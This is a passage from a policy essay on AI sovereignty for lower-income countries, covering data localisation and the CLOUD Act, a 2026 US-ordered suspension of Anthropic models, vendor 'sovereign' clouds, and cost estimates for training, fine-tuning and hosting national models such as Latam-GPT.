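Tanner and colleagues rated countries on a similar but longer list of layers. They rated China a leader in every layer, the United States in all except physical inputs, and the European Union in all except computing hardware. They placed India in a middle group of countries that lead in three to seven layers. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from public statistics, and even a leader may need foreign parts. Most of the countries reported to have attended the Bangkok summit would fall into the group that leads in no layer.

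Chips are the hardest layer to control. Nvidia designs most of the powerful ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the United States restricts their export. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that these restrictions seriously delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) claims that losing control at one layer limits control at all the layers above. That is plainly true of electricity. It is only partly true of chips, because a chip that has already arrived keeps working if relations with the seller worsen. Access to a rented model can be cut off the same day. Dependence on imported goods therefore usually does harm more slowly than dependence on imported services, and gives a government time to find an alternative.

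Data centres cause the most confusion. A data centre can stand in Jakarta, belong to an American company and run on chips from Taiwan. As Stanford HAI points out, people judge "compute sovereignty" by the centre's location, its owner's nationality or its chip supplier's nationality, and get different answers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, which leaves 10% for about 190 other countries, but it doesn't say whether it counts location or ownership.

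Sven Soomuste's remarks about Estonia concern the application layer. A tax office can replace the underlying model if it has written down its own procedures and employs people who can change the software. If only the supplier knows how the system picks companies for inspection, the office depends on that supplier, even if the model runs on the office's own computers. Controlling this layer costs far less than building a chip factory, but it requires skilled staff whom a poor country may struggle to keep.

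A supplier obeys a country's AI law only if it would rather comply than leave. Any parliament can pass such a law, which makes law look like the cheapest layer of sovereignty, but a country of 100,000 people can't threaten Google with the loss of much business. This is one reason Erin Black wanted countries to negotiate together.

### A health ministry's records

Loefstrand warned in Bangkok that data localisation, a legal requirement to keep data in the country, can be only symbolic. For example, a health ministry could comply with such a law by storing its patient records with an American cloud company in a local data centre.

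For visibility, the ministry needs to know who opened which records, and when. The supplier can provide logs, but its software writes them and its administrators run the machines, so the ministry would also want an outside auditor. Even then, the ministry might not learn that a foreign authority had asked for the data. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, a Microsoft representative named Carniaux told the French Senate in 2025 that the company wants to tell customers about such requests but must first ask the American authorities for permission.

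Enforceability depends mostly on encryption, which scrambles the records so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read them. If the supplier holds the key, it can read the records or hand them over. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft sells a version of its cloud in which customers keep the key elsewhere and can withdraw it at any time. This protects stored records well, but when a doctor searches them or an AI system summarises them, the computer normally has to unscramble them first. Confidential computing does this inside a protected part of the processor, which reduces the exposure but requires the ministry to trust the chip's maker.

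The supplier's home country can also demand the data, and localisation helps least against this. The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, which Congress added in 2018 through the CLOUD Act, requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. American investigators can therefore serve a legal order on the company, which retrieves the records from its own machines abroad. They don't need to enter the data centre or ask the host country.

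The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* replies that the act only clarified an old principle, and that investigators must still meet high legal standards. Carniaux said Microsoft had never been required to give American authorities this French data. But he wouldn't guarantee under oath that it never would, because the company can refuse only requests that are formally unfounded. The risk to any one patient is probably small, but a ministry still can't guarantee to parliament that no foreign court can reach the records.

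Choosing a supplier from another country changes which foreign law applies, but may not protect data from foreign legal demands. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered the French company OVHcloud to hand over data stored in Europe, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. OVHcloud's Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the data, but the judge reasoned that the parent company has to obey Canadian law because it does business in Canada. Britain has a similar power, and EU courts can order providers in other member states to produce data wherever it is stored, according to the law firm Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*. Even a local company might face such orders if it sold its services abroad.

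The last test is reversibility, or whether the ministry can leave its supplier. To do so, it needs its records in a format that another system can read, a new host with enough capacity, and staff who understand both systems. Hospitals also have to keep working during the move. Afterwards, the ministry can't easily prove that the old supplier has deleted every backup, but if it held the only encryption key, it can destroy the key to make any remaining copies unreadable.

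In 2019 France chose Microsoft, without a competitive tender, to host its Health Data Hub, a research database covering millions of citizens, PYMNTS reported. The national data protection authority objected to the reach of American law and refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset. A 2024 law then required specially protected hosting for sensitive data. In April 2026 France picked a French company, Scaleway, and the new platform should be fully running between late 2026 and early 2027, according to *France moves public health data from Microsoft to French cloud provider* (Leistner, 2026).

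The departure will therefore come about seven years after the original choice. Most of those years went on legal and political argument, so they are a poor measure of how long the technical work takes. The hub also never received all the data it was meant to hold, which makes it easier to move than a working hospital system. France also had domestic cloud companies to choose from, which many of the countries represented in Bangkok do not have.

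With its own keys, an outside auditor and a rehearsed exit, the imaginary ministry could do reasonably well on all three tests, and none of these measures depends on where the data centre is. Keeping the data centre in the country does have some advantages, because local courts can reach the machines and the records stay available if an undersea cable breaks. But Stanford HAI warns that strict localisation can hold back innovation, make international research harder and create security weaknesses. For example, a small country with one data centre might lose all its records in a flood if the law forbids a backup abroad.

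### The argument from dependence

Supporters of sovereignty in Bangkok saw the health ministry's problem as part of a larger pattern. According to India Today NE, Haobam Joyremba warned of technological lock-in and unchecked data extraction, and the delegates who complained of "digital colonisation" also objected to licence fees being paid abroad.

The argument goes roughly as follows. A government adopts a foreign system because it is good and, at first, cheap. Staff learn it, other software connects to it, and the old procedures disappear, so leaving becomes more expensive each year. The supplier can then raise its prices or change its terms. It also learns from the country's data, while local engineers never get the practice they need to build an alternative. After ten years the country has paid a great deal and can do little more for itself than when it began. This is the "import bill"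 Soomuste warned about.

Lock-in is real, but it is stronger at some layers of AI than at others. Meinhardt and colleagues say that moving from Nvidia to a rival chipmaker would bring high costs, including extensive rewriting of code. Replacing one chatbot model with another is usually much easier, because many accept requests in the same format. The main work is checking that the new model gives good answers, which is harder for a government in Manipur than for one in Paris because few tests exist in Meitei.

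Some organisations have reduced their dependence on Microsoft. The French gendarmerie, a police force, began moving all its systems to free software in the 2000s, and less than 2% of its workstations still have Microsoft Office, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, an account of a parliamentary inquiry. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is moving 30,000 government workstations away from Microsoft's tools, Leistner reported. These are rich, well-staffed administrations, and they are replacing office software rather than AI. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures on what it costs a low-income country to change AI supplier, so the cost of switching is unknown for the countries that worry most about being locked in.

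The import bill is a fairly weak objection to buying AI from abroad. Countries also import tractors and vaccines, which are worth buying if they bring in more than they cost. The French inquiry estimated that public spending on software from non-European companies was about €1.5 billion a year, or €22 per person, which hardly threatens the French economy. Poorer governments have more reason to worry because they often have to pay in dollars, so a fall in their own currency makes the same service more expensive. Soomuste also complained that the country doesn't learn anything from what it buys. A government can sometimes fix that by insisting that its own staff help build the system.

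Data extraction is harder to assess because the phrase covers everything from theft to a fair exchange. For instance, Iceland gave OpenAI access to high-quality language data as part of a partnership to preserve Icelandic, and a small language community may well want that. A clearer problem is that suppliers can set the terms alone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American company required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but a foreign ministry whose country's law forbade such retention would have had to use a different model.

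### When a supplier switches off

Four months after the summit, the fear of sudden withdrawal came true. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm and disabled both models for all customers that day because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a policy newsletter by consensusdrift. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. Anthropic believed the concern was a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the weakness was minor.

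Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, called the shutdown the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI. DW reported that Britain, a close ally, asked for an exemption and didn't get one. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic had restored access by the next day (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

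The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) mentions earlier cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. Suppliers also withdraw for their own reasons, as when OpenAI shelved a planned computing project in Britain that was meant to be part of the country's sovereign AI.

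These cases show that the danger is real but give little indication of how often to expect it. The French council, which wants Europe to become more independent, considers a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary cloud and office services unlikely. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so a ministry using one of them would have been unaffected, while a hospital that had built its emergency triage around Fable 5 would have faced serious disruption that weekend.

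The June order also showed that keeping data in the country, the usual remedy, doesn't protect access to a model. An Indian company that kept all its data in Mumbai lost Fable 5 just as quickly as one that kept its data in Virginia. The French council makes the same point about France, though it thinks hosting data and compute at home might give a government some leverage in negotiations with Washington. An open-weight model on the company's own machines would have kept running, as would a model rented from another supplier that the order didn't cover.

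### The costs of going it alone

Critics of sovereignty mostly accept that the risks exist but argue that pursuing sovereignty would be worse. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty a trap eleven days after the Anthropic order. He argued that countries that try to own everything will build small copies of last year's technology and pay more for cloud services that do less. Tanner and colleagues also warn of duplicated and underused public investment. A data centre is particularly risky for a poor country to buy, because its chips age quickly whether or not anyone uses them.

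Helberg speaks for a government that wants to sell American AI abroad, but he is right about the economics of copying the whole stack. His objection is weaker against what people in Bangkok proposed. Nandi said that sovereignty wasn't about isolation, and Ansu Sooful said Africa didn't need to copy the infrastructure of rich countries. Helberg also said little about the problem his own government had just created. As consensusdrift points out, he relied on trusted coalitions without explaining what would stop the strongest member from withdrawing its technology.

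A related worry is that citizens get worse tools. Patients suffer if a health service has to use a national model that misses diagnoses a foreign one would catch. CSET notes that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. Supporters of national models reply that the best model in English may not be the best in Odia or Meitei, and that many government tasks, such as sorting letters, don't need the most powerful model. A ministry can test both sides' claims by running the local and foreign systems on the same few hundred real cases and seeing which makes fewer serious mistakes.

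Governments can also use sovereignty to justify protecting local firms. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wants Europe to favour its own companies in public procurement, and argues that China and the United States already favour theirs. Protection may help a young company survive until it can compete, but it may also leave a ministry with an expensive supplier that has no reason to improve and whose well-connected owners will fight any attempt to open the market. A buyer can reduce this risk by specifying what it needs, such as its own keys, a tested way to switch suppliers and support in local languages, rather than the supplier's nationality. PYMNTS reported that France assessed Scaleway on more than 350 technical criteria, which gave the losing companies something specific to dispute.

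The most serious objection to AI sovereignty is that every measure that keeps foreigners away from a country's data gives its own officials more control. Tanner and colleagues describe how China built its "cyber sovereignty" policy on a national firewall that greatly extended the state's power over information. According to Stanford HAI, authoritarian governments have used earlier talk of digital sovereignty to justify censorship and surveillance. Records about a journalist or a member of a persecuted minority may be safer on a foreign server than in the interior ministry. The published accounts of the Bangkok panels hardly mention this objection.

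Supporters can fairly answer that a foreign company is an unreliable protector, since it may cooperate with the government to keep its licence, but that doesn't justify giving the government more control. It would be better to apply Loefstrand's tests to the state as well. Patients should be able to see who has opened their records, independent courts should be able to stop misuse, and people should be able to withdraw data they gave voluntarily. Stanford HAI mentions a Māori initiative in which guardianship and the community's consent govern the use of data. Such an arrangement would suit Manipur's minorities better than control from Delhi or Imphal, because it gives the people described in the data some of the sovereignty over it.

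### Sovereignty from the same suppliers

The companies that countries fear depending on now sell them "sovereign" AI systems. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in Paris in 2023 that every country needed its own sovereign AI. Such sales reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. By June 2026 Meinhardt and colleagues had found 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam, where Nvidia had led or supported building what it calls AI factories. They also counted 18 national partnerships with OpenAI. According to CSET, Chinese companies such as Zhipu AI also offer governments "sovereign" systems, which run on local machines but still depend on Chinese technology.

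Critics call this "sovereignty washing". How far the criticism is fair depends on the product. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the sovereign clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft into three types, which protect against different things:

| Type of cloud | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign company runs it, with added controls | Data leaving the country and, if the customer holds the keys, the company reading it | American law still applies to the company, which can still switch off the service |
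| A local company runs it on the foreign company's technology | Most foreign demands for data | Dependence on the foreign technology |
| Local staff run it on machines cut off from the supplier's network | Foreign demands and sudden disconnection | Higher cost, and doubts about how complete the separation is |

A ministry wastes its money if it buys the first type believing it is getting the third. Microsoft and Amazon have partly conceded the limits by promising to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, since they wouldn't need to promise this if such an order couldn't apply to them. Some buyers do benefit, though. Meinhardt and colleagues found that several projects gave local developers their first real access to powerful chips. Their conclusions are fairly critical, even though Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

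Local suppliers don't fully solve the problem either. All the smaller "sovereign" companies in the survey, including Thailand's SIAM.AI, depend on foreign chips, cloud partners or models. Kerry (2026) wrote in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of these projects will probably leave countries dependent on a different mix of suppliers, which may still be an improvement if no single supplier can stop the whole system.

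### What is worth paying for

Sovereignty is easiest to judge as a kind of insurance. Suppose that losing a foreign AI service for a month would cost a ministry $5 million, and that keeping a working fallback costs $200,000 a year. If the fallback prevented the whole loss, it would pay for itself when the chance of a cut-off was above 4% a year ($200,000 divided by $5 million). If losing the service would cost only $500,000, the same fallback would pay for itself only when the chance was above 40%. These numbers are invented and leave out benefits such as local skills, but they show why a government should protect its hospital records and border systems before its tourism chatbot.

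This also suggests how much capacity to build. *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends enough compute to make dependence reversible, without trying to own the entire stack. Stanford HAI similarly thinks limited domestic compute can be justified as a fallback, but going much further quickly brings economic costs and environmental harm.

A low-income country would probably get the most for its money by holding its own encryption keys, keeping copies of its records in open formats, and employing a few people who understand its systems. Once a year it should try to run an important service without its main supplier. A government that has never done this doesn't know whether it can leave that supplier, regardless of its contract or data localisation law. A national data centre can wait until the country has reliable electricity and enough users to keep the machines busy.

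## Can a country with little money build its own AI?

As an alternative to competing with the largest models, Sebastian Werner proposed a practical first step, which The American Bazaar quoted as "to start to own and host your models, pre-train and fine-tune them". The cheapest of these jobs costs a few dollars and takes an afternoon, while the most expensive costs millions and needs a large team. Ansu Sooful's plan for Africa was more modest. The American Bazaar reported no prices from either man.

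Both plans rely on open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model on their own machines and change it.

### Four ways to make a model local

A country can train a model from scratch or start from another developer's model. It can train that model further on local text, fine-tune it on examples of a task, or leave it unchanged and give it local documents to use as reference. Training from scratch is by far the most expensive method.

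The World Bank puts the cost of training one of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller models cost much less. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 4.4 million chip-hours, costing almost $9 million. Both chip figures are round assumptions, and rental prices change quickly. The total covers one successful run, but not salaries, failed attempts or collecting the text. Hardly any language except English has that much text, so a national model would probably still learn mostly from English.

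In continued training, developers take a finished model and train it further in the same way on a large amount of local text, mainly to give it new knowledge. With 300 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the same model would need a fiftieth of the computing, which would cost about $175,000. Continued training also requires engineers who can keep the model from losing its old abilities.

Fine-tuning improves a model at a particular task using a much smaller set of examples. A health ministry might write 10,000 examples, each a patient's question with a good answer, averaging 500 tokens. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on all of them three times would take one chip about half an hour and cost a dollar, so a hundred attempts would cost about $100. Writing the examples would cost far more, because at ten minutes each they would take one nurse about ten months.

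The cheapest method is retrieval-augmented generation, which needs no training. A developer splits a ministry's documents into short passages, and a program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. If a rule changes, an official replaces the document. The World Bank reports that the city of Buenos Aires added such a system to Boti, its WhatsApp chatbot, to help people through more than 1,300 government procedures. The city developed it with Amazon's cloud company, so a cheap local system can still depend on a foreign supplier.

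| Method | Data | Computing for training | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from nothing | Trillions of tokens | About $9 million for one run of a mid-sized model | A large team of AI engineers |
| Continued training | Billions of tokens of local text | About $175,000 for the same model | AI engineers, and people to collect and license text |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of good examples | From $1 to a few hundred dollars for a small model | One or two engineers, and experts to write examples |
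| Retrieval | Up-to-date digital documents | None | Software developers, and officials to maintain the documents |

The computing costs in the table are estimates based on the assumptions above. A fifth method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers. It can produce a cheap model that runs on modest machines, but some people object that it appropriates the larger model's abilities, and some AI companies forbid customers to build competing models from their models' output.

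Most ministries should start with retrieval, because it is easy to correct and lets them see which questions people ask. But it can't make up for a base model that is weak in the language. A model that works well in Hindi but very poorly in Meitei will misinterpret a Meitei land law even when retrieval supplies the right page. The country then needs fine-tuning or, more likely, continued training.

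### The arithmetic of low-rank fine-tuning

Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them, while low-rank adaptation leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction to add to the matrix.

The correction is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, one has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and the other has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so there are 131,072 to train, or 0.8% of the number in the original matrix. The product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that can adjust every number in the original. But all its rows are mixtures of the same 16 patterns, which limits how complicated the change can be. A rank of 32 would allow more complicated changes and double the numbers to train to 262,144.

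Low-rank adaptation mainly saves memory. During ordinary training, the computer stores each parameter, the direction in which to change it, and a record of recent changes, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a standard H100 chip. With low-rank adaptation, the frozen parameters take 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total, and the trainable part adds about one more if it is 0.8% throughout the model. The whole job then fits easily on one chip, so a team with a single good machine can do it.

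The finished correction is also small, about 125 megabytes compared with 16 gigabytes for the full model. A government could keep one shared model and store separate corrections for health, farming and the courts.

The computing time falls much less than you would expect from the 0.8%, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. The computer skips only the step that works out changes to the frozen parameters, which saves about a third of the calculations. Low-rank adaptation also leaves the tokeniser unchanged, so Meitei text still breaks into as many tokens as before. A correction made of 16 patterns works better for teaching a model to answer in the style of a clinic than for teaching it a language it has hardly seen.

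Fine-tuning doesn't make the model cheaper to run. Engineers can permanently add the correction to the original matrix, but the matrix stays the same size, so every answer takes as much computing as before.

### Running a model for millions of people

Suppose five million people each ask a government chatbot two questions a day, and each question and its answer together take 1,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, those 10 billion tokens a day would cost $100,000, or $36.5 million a year. In a language that needs three times as many tokens as English, the service would cost over $100 million a year.

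Prices can be far lower than that. The World Bank reports that the cost of a million tokens from a model about as good as the first ChatGPT fell from $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 in late 2024. At $0.07, the same chatbot would cost about $256,000 a year. But the first ChatGPT made frequent mistakes, which a ministry might accept in answers about opening hours but not in answers about medicines. At either price, the yearly bill is far larger than the dollar spent on fine-tuning.

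Hosting the model, as Werner recommended, replaces the price per token with a fixed cost. A rented server with eight chips at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. If a commercial service charged $1 per million tokens, the ministry would save money by hosting only if it handled more than about 380,000 questions a day. Paying staff to keep the server running at night would raise that number. The World Bank likewise expects a commercial service to be cheaper when use is light and a country's own model to pay off as use grows. A small country may have other reasons to host a model, such as keeping patients' questions private, but it probably won't save money.

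### What Latin America got for $550,000

Latam-GPT is the clearest test of what a small budget can buy. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the project, which involved nearly 200 professionals and more than 60 institutions from 15 countries. The team started with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on regional text. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* gives court decisions from Buenos Aires and school textbooks from Colombia as examples of this text.

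The work cost $550,000, which came from CENIA and the Development Bank of Latin America, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. The training text was about 300 billion tokens, so the estimated $175,000 for computing fits within the budget. But that budget is less than $3,000 per professional, so the participating institutions must have paid most of the salaries. The first version also used Amazon's cloud. CENIA planned to train later versions on a $4.5 million supercomputer in northern Chile, which costs eight times as much as the model did.

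CENIA released LatamGPT's parameters on 1 June 2026 without test results. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (Araujo, 2026) therefore compared the model in Spanish with three other open-weight models. One was Meta's own version of Llama 3.1, trained to follow instructions. The others, Google's Gemma 4 and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3.6, were newer and less than half the size.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
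|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, facts about Latin America | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque, Latin American culture | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, reasoning in academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| HeadQA, medical exams | 51.2 | 50.4 | – | 52.0 |

(All scores are percentages. Gemma's result on the medical exams was below chance, almost certainly because of a fault in the test, so the table leaves it out.)

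These results are disappointing. Latam-GPT came first on CHOCLO, but by only 1.9 points over the model it was meant to improve on. The test has almost 105,000 questions, so that lead is too large to be luck, though CENIA made both the model and the test and may have used similar sources for them. On Trueque, which has only 500 questions, Latam-GPT beat Llama by 13 questions, which could easily be chance. Gemma's lead of almost 13 points on the same test is too large to be explained that way. In academic reasoning, Latam-GPT was 16 points behind Llama and 37 behind Gemma. Araujo didn't test it against the best closed models, which would probably have beaten it by more.

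The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns from new material. In an earlier post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo described the lower scores as a result of the regional training. The later post is more careful, because Meta and CENIA had each trained Llama to follow instructions in their own way, which may explain part of the gap. CENIA hasn't released the intermediate version that could settle the question.

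Gemma and Qwen are ahead because they are about two years newer than Llama 3.1, not because of forgetting. A project that adapts an old model starts with that model's limits, and by the time CENIA finished, smaller models had overtaken the one it had chosen. They are also cheaper to run, since a model with 31 billion parameters needs less than half as much computing per token as one with 70 billion.

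CENIA offers the model free to companies and public bodies. According to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, suggested that it could help hospitals with logistical problems. That seems a poor match, because scheduling operating theatres depends more on reasoning than on knowing regional dishes and traditions. A hospital would probably do better with Gemma and a searchable collection of its own documents.

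Few people seem to have used Latam-GPT so far. *LatamGPT*, the project's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed a count of 891 in late July 2026, most likely the number of downloads in a month. The project's small text-filtering program had about 1,980. Someone had also reported a bug that made the model repeat one word over and over. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a single copy can serve a whole ministry, but there was no sign of mass use in the model's first two months.

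The project may still have been worth half a million dollars. Araujo argues that its lasting contribution is the collected text and the tests, because other developers can use them with any future model. The participants also learned how to train a large model. But a government could search the same text through retrieval at much lower cost, so a country that mainly wants better public services should pay for data and tests before a model.

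### Models from India, Kenya and the Gulf

India spent far more and trained models from scratch. The World Bank reports that India's government gave the company Sarvam AI use of more than 4,000 H100 chips for six months. That is over 17 million chip-hours, which would cost about $35 million at $2 each. According to a newspaper report cited by the World Bank, the grant was expected to be worth 2.2 billion rupees, then about $26 million. In February 2026, Sarvam released two models for Indian languages, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

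Building from scratch let Sarvam design the efficient tokeniser that makes its models cheap to use in Indian languages. Latam-GPT's approach could hardly have provided this benefit. But the low cost doesn't show that the answers are right, and it is unclear how many people use the models. Sarvam is also a poor guide to what Malawi or Laos could do, because India has many more programmers than most developing countries. In 2025 it had more AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, than any rich country in the World Bank's comparison except the United States.

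A Kenyan model may be more useful to countries with little money. The organisation Jacaranda Health built UlizaLlama by adapting Meta's Llama for Swahili, and later extended it to five African languages. It answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers through a text-message service called PROMPTS, which more than three million people have joined. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often. The trial tested the whole service, including its routine messages, so the model may account for only part of the benefit. Jacaranda built its model to meet a need it had already chosen, while CENIA looked for uses only after building its own.

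The United Arab Emirates extended its Falcon models with training in Arabic and its regional dialects. In one test cited by the World Bank, a model's accuracy fell from 90% to about 55% when the testers introduced Egyptian Arabic. The Emirates are rich, but Falcon is open, so poorer Arabic-speaking countries can adapt it without paying for the original training.

Developers in South-East Asia released 35 language models for the region between 2020 and 2024. One of the best known is SEA-LION, which Singaporean researchers first released in 2023, according to SpaceDaily. The World Bank writes that SEA-LION and Latam-GPT can sometimes outperform the largest global models in local languages, but it gives no scores to support this. Models for local languages don't always come from local companies. SeaLLM, another of the region's models, comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

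### Depending on open models

By late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones, and most of the best open-weight models were Chinese. That delay makes little difference to a chatbot about school enrolment, but it matters more in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where criminals may already be using newer models.

A country that downloads a Chinese model has a copy that nobody can switch off, unlike a country that rents an American one, but it still depends on the developer to publish the next version. Chinese developers also have to follow their government's rules on political content, which may influence the model's answers about Taiwan or Tibet. The country still needs chips, most likely of American design, or a cloud company that has them.

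Werner argued that only the people who design a system can make sure it is impartial. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model has designed just a small part of it. The World Bank cites research that found several models from rich countries repeatedly linked some groups in India with good qualities and others with bad ones. Fine-tuning can suppress such answers without removing all the associations that produced them. Local engineers can at least test an open model as often as they like and correct the problems they find, while a closed model may change without warning.

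The supply of open models isn't guaranteed either. Companies usually give technology away when they expect to earn more from related products than they lose on the technology, and that expectation can change. Meta, whose free models underlie Latam-GPT and UlizaLlama, has paused work on its most powerful open model and released its newer Muse Spark as a closed one.

The open share of new notable models fell from 56% in 2020 to 45% in 2022, rose to 50% in 2023 and stayed at around 40% in 2024 and 2025. The World Bank reports a steady decline since 2020 and sees a "closing window", which overstates the trend. The number of open models could also have grown while their share fell. The best open models could end up coming from a few companies in one country, which could all change course under the same political pressure. That is probably a greater danger than open models disappearing.

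A government can prepare to switch models by keeping its documents, fine-tuning examples and tests separate from any particular model. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, the engineers could apply the same material, including the 10,000 questions and answers, to another model within weeks. They would have to train a new correction, because the old one's parameters fit only the original model.

### The World Bank's "small AI"

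Sooful's modest systems resemble an approach that the World Bank promoted heavily in 2026. The bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines small AI as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems where infrastructure and skills are limited. On 12 October, eight months after AIFOD's summit, World Bank president Ajay Banga discussed the idea in Bangkok with Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Tharman Shanmugaratnam, president of Singapore. Banga said the term came from a meeting of a jobs council that Tharman co-chairs, according to ThaiPublica's *“Small AI” เปิดโอกาสประเทศกำลังพัฒนา* (2026).

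The term can mean a language model with few parameters, or a program that does a single job, such as recognising a crop disease. The World Bank also uses it for a very large model in a distant data centre that people reach by text or voice call from a basic phone. In each case the user needs little equipment, but the third kind leaves a country just as dependent on a foreign supplier as any other rented model.

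Small models have improved quickly. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion had reached that level. A model with up to 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection, while one with 10 billion to 100 billion needs a server.

The evidence for small AI comes mostly from individual tools. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, was better than agricultural advisers at recognising diseased leaves. In a comparison on Nigerian Twitter posts, a small fine-tuned model detected hate speech better than a much larger one. For narrow tasks like these, a small model can be the best tool regardless of price.

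Cough Against TB, an app that screens people for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, flagged nine out of ten people who had the disease, according to the website of its developer, Wadhwani AI. That figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. Suppose that 50 people in a district of 10,000 have tuberculosis. The app would find 45 of them. If it also flagged 30% of the healthy people, the district would need about 3,000 laboratory tests to confirm those 45 cases. If it flagged only 5% of them, the district would need about 540.

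The World Bank's favourite example is Rori, the mathematics tutor behind the learning gains in Ghana. But Rori runs on a large model in the cloud, which fits poorly with Banga's description of small AI, quoted in China Daily, as something that "enables local data processing". Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. Rori needs both, although countries can rent them. Rori also uses scripted lessons, so some of the gain may come from regular practice rather than the AI.

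The World Bank has reported this result inconsistently. In the Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026), a Bank specialist said the pupils used the tutor for an hour a day. The World Development Report gives two half-hour sessions a week, a seventh as much. A ministry that planned its timetable and phone budget around the incorrect daily figure would pay for far more than the trial required.

Evidence about jobs is even weaker, although the October debate was called "Small AI: More and Better Jobs". *AI, austerity and private profits* (2026), published by Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt and development, complained that nobody at the meetings offered evidence on the number or quality of jobs created. Eurodad wants more public finance and debt relief, so it was unlikely to welcome a programme built around private investment, but its complaint is fair. A tool that helps a farmer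 save a cassava crop can be useful without creating a job, and the World Bank would do better to promote it for that usefulness.

### Lesser tools for poorer countries?

One criticism of small AI is that it could leave poor countries with apps for narrow tasks, such as recognising leaves, while rich countries get systems that can do almost any office task. The World Bank partly agrees, saying that small models can do less, especially in complex or open-ended work, and fail more often in unfamiliar conditions. A screening tool for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training images.

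Defenders can reply that many users have no better alternative. A farmer without a signal can't use a more powerful model in an American data centre. Small models are also improving, so phones may be able to run models next year that need a server today. But the best models will also have improved by then, and the gap may stay as wide.

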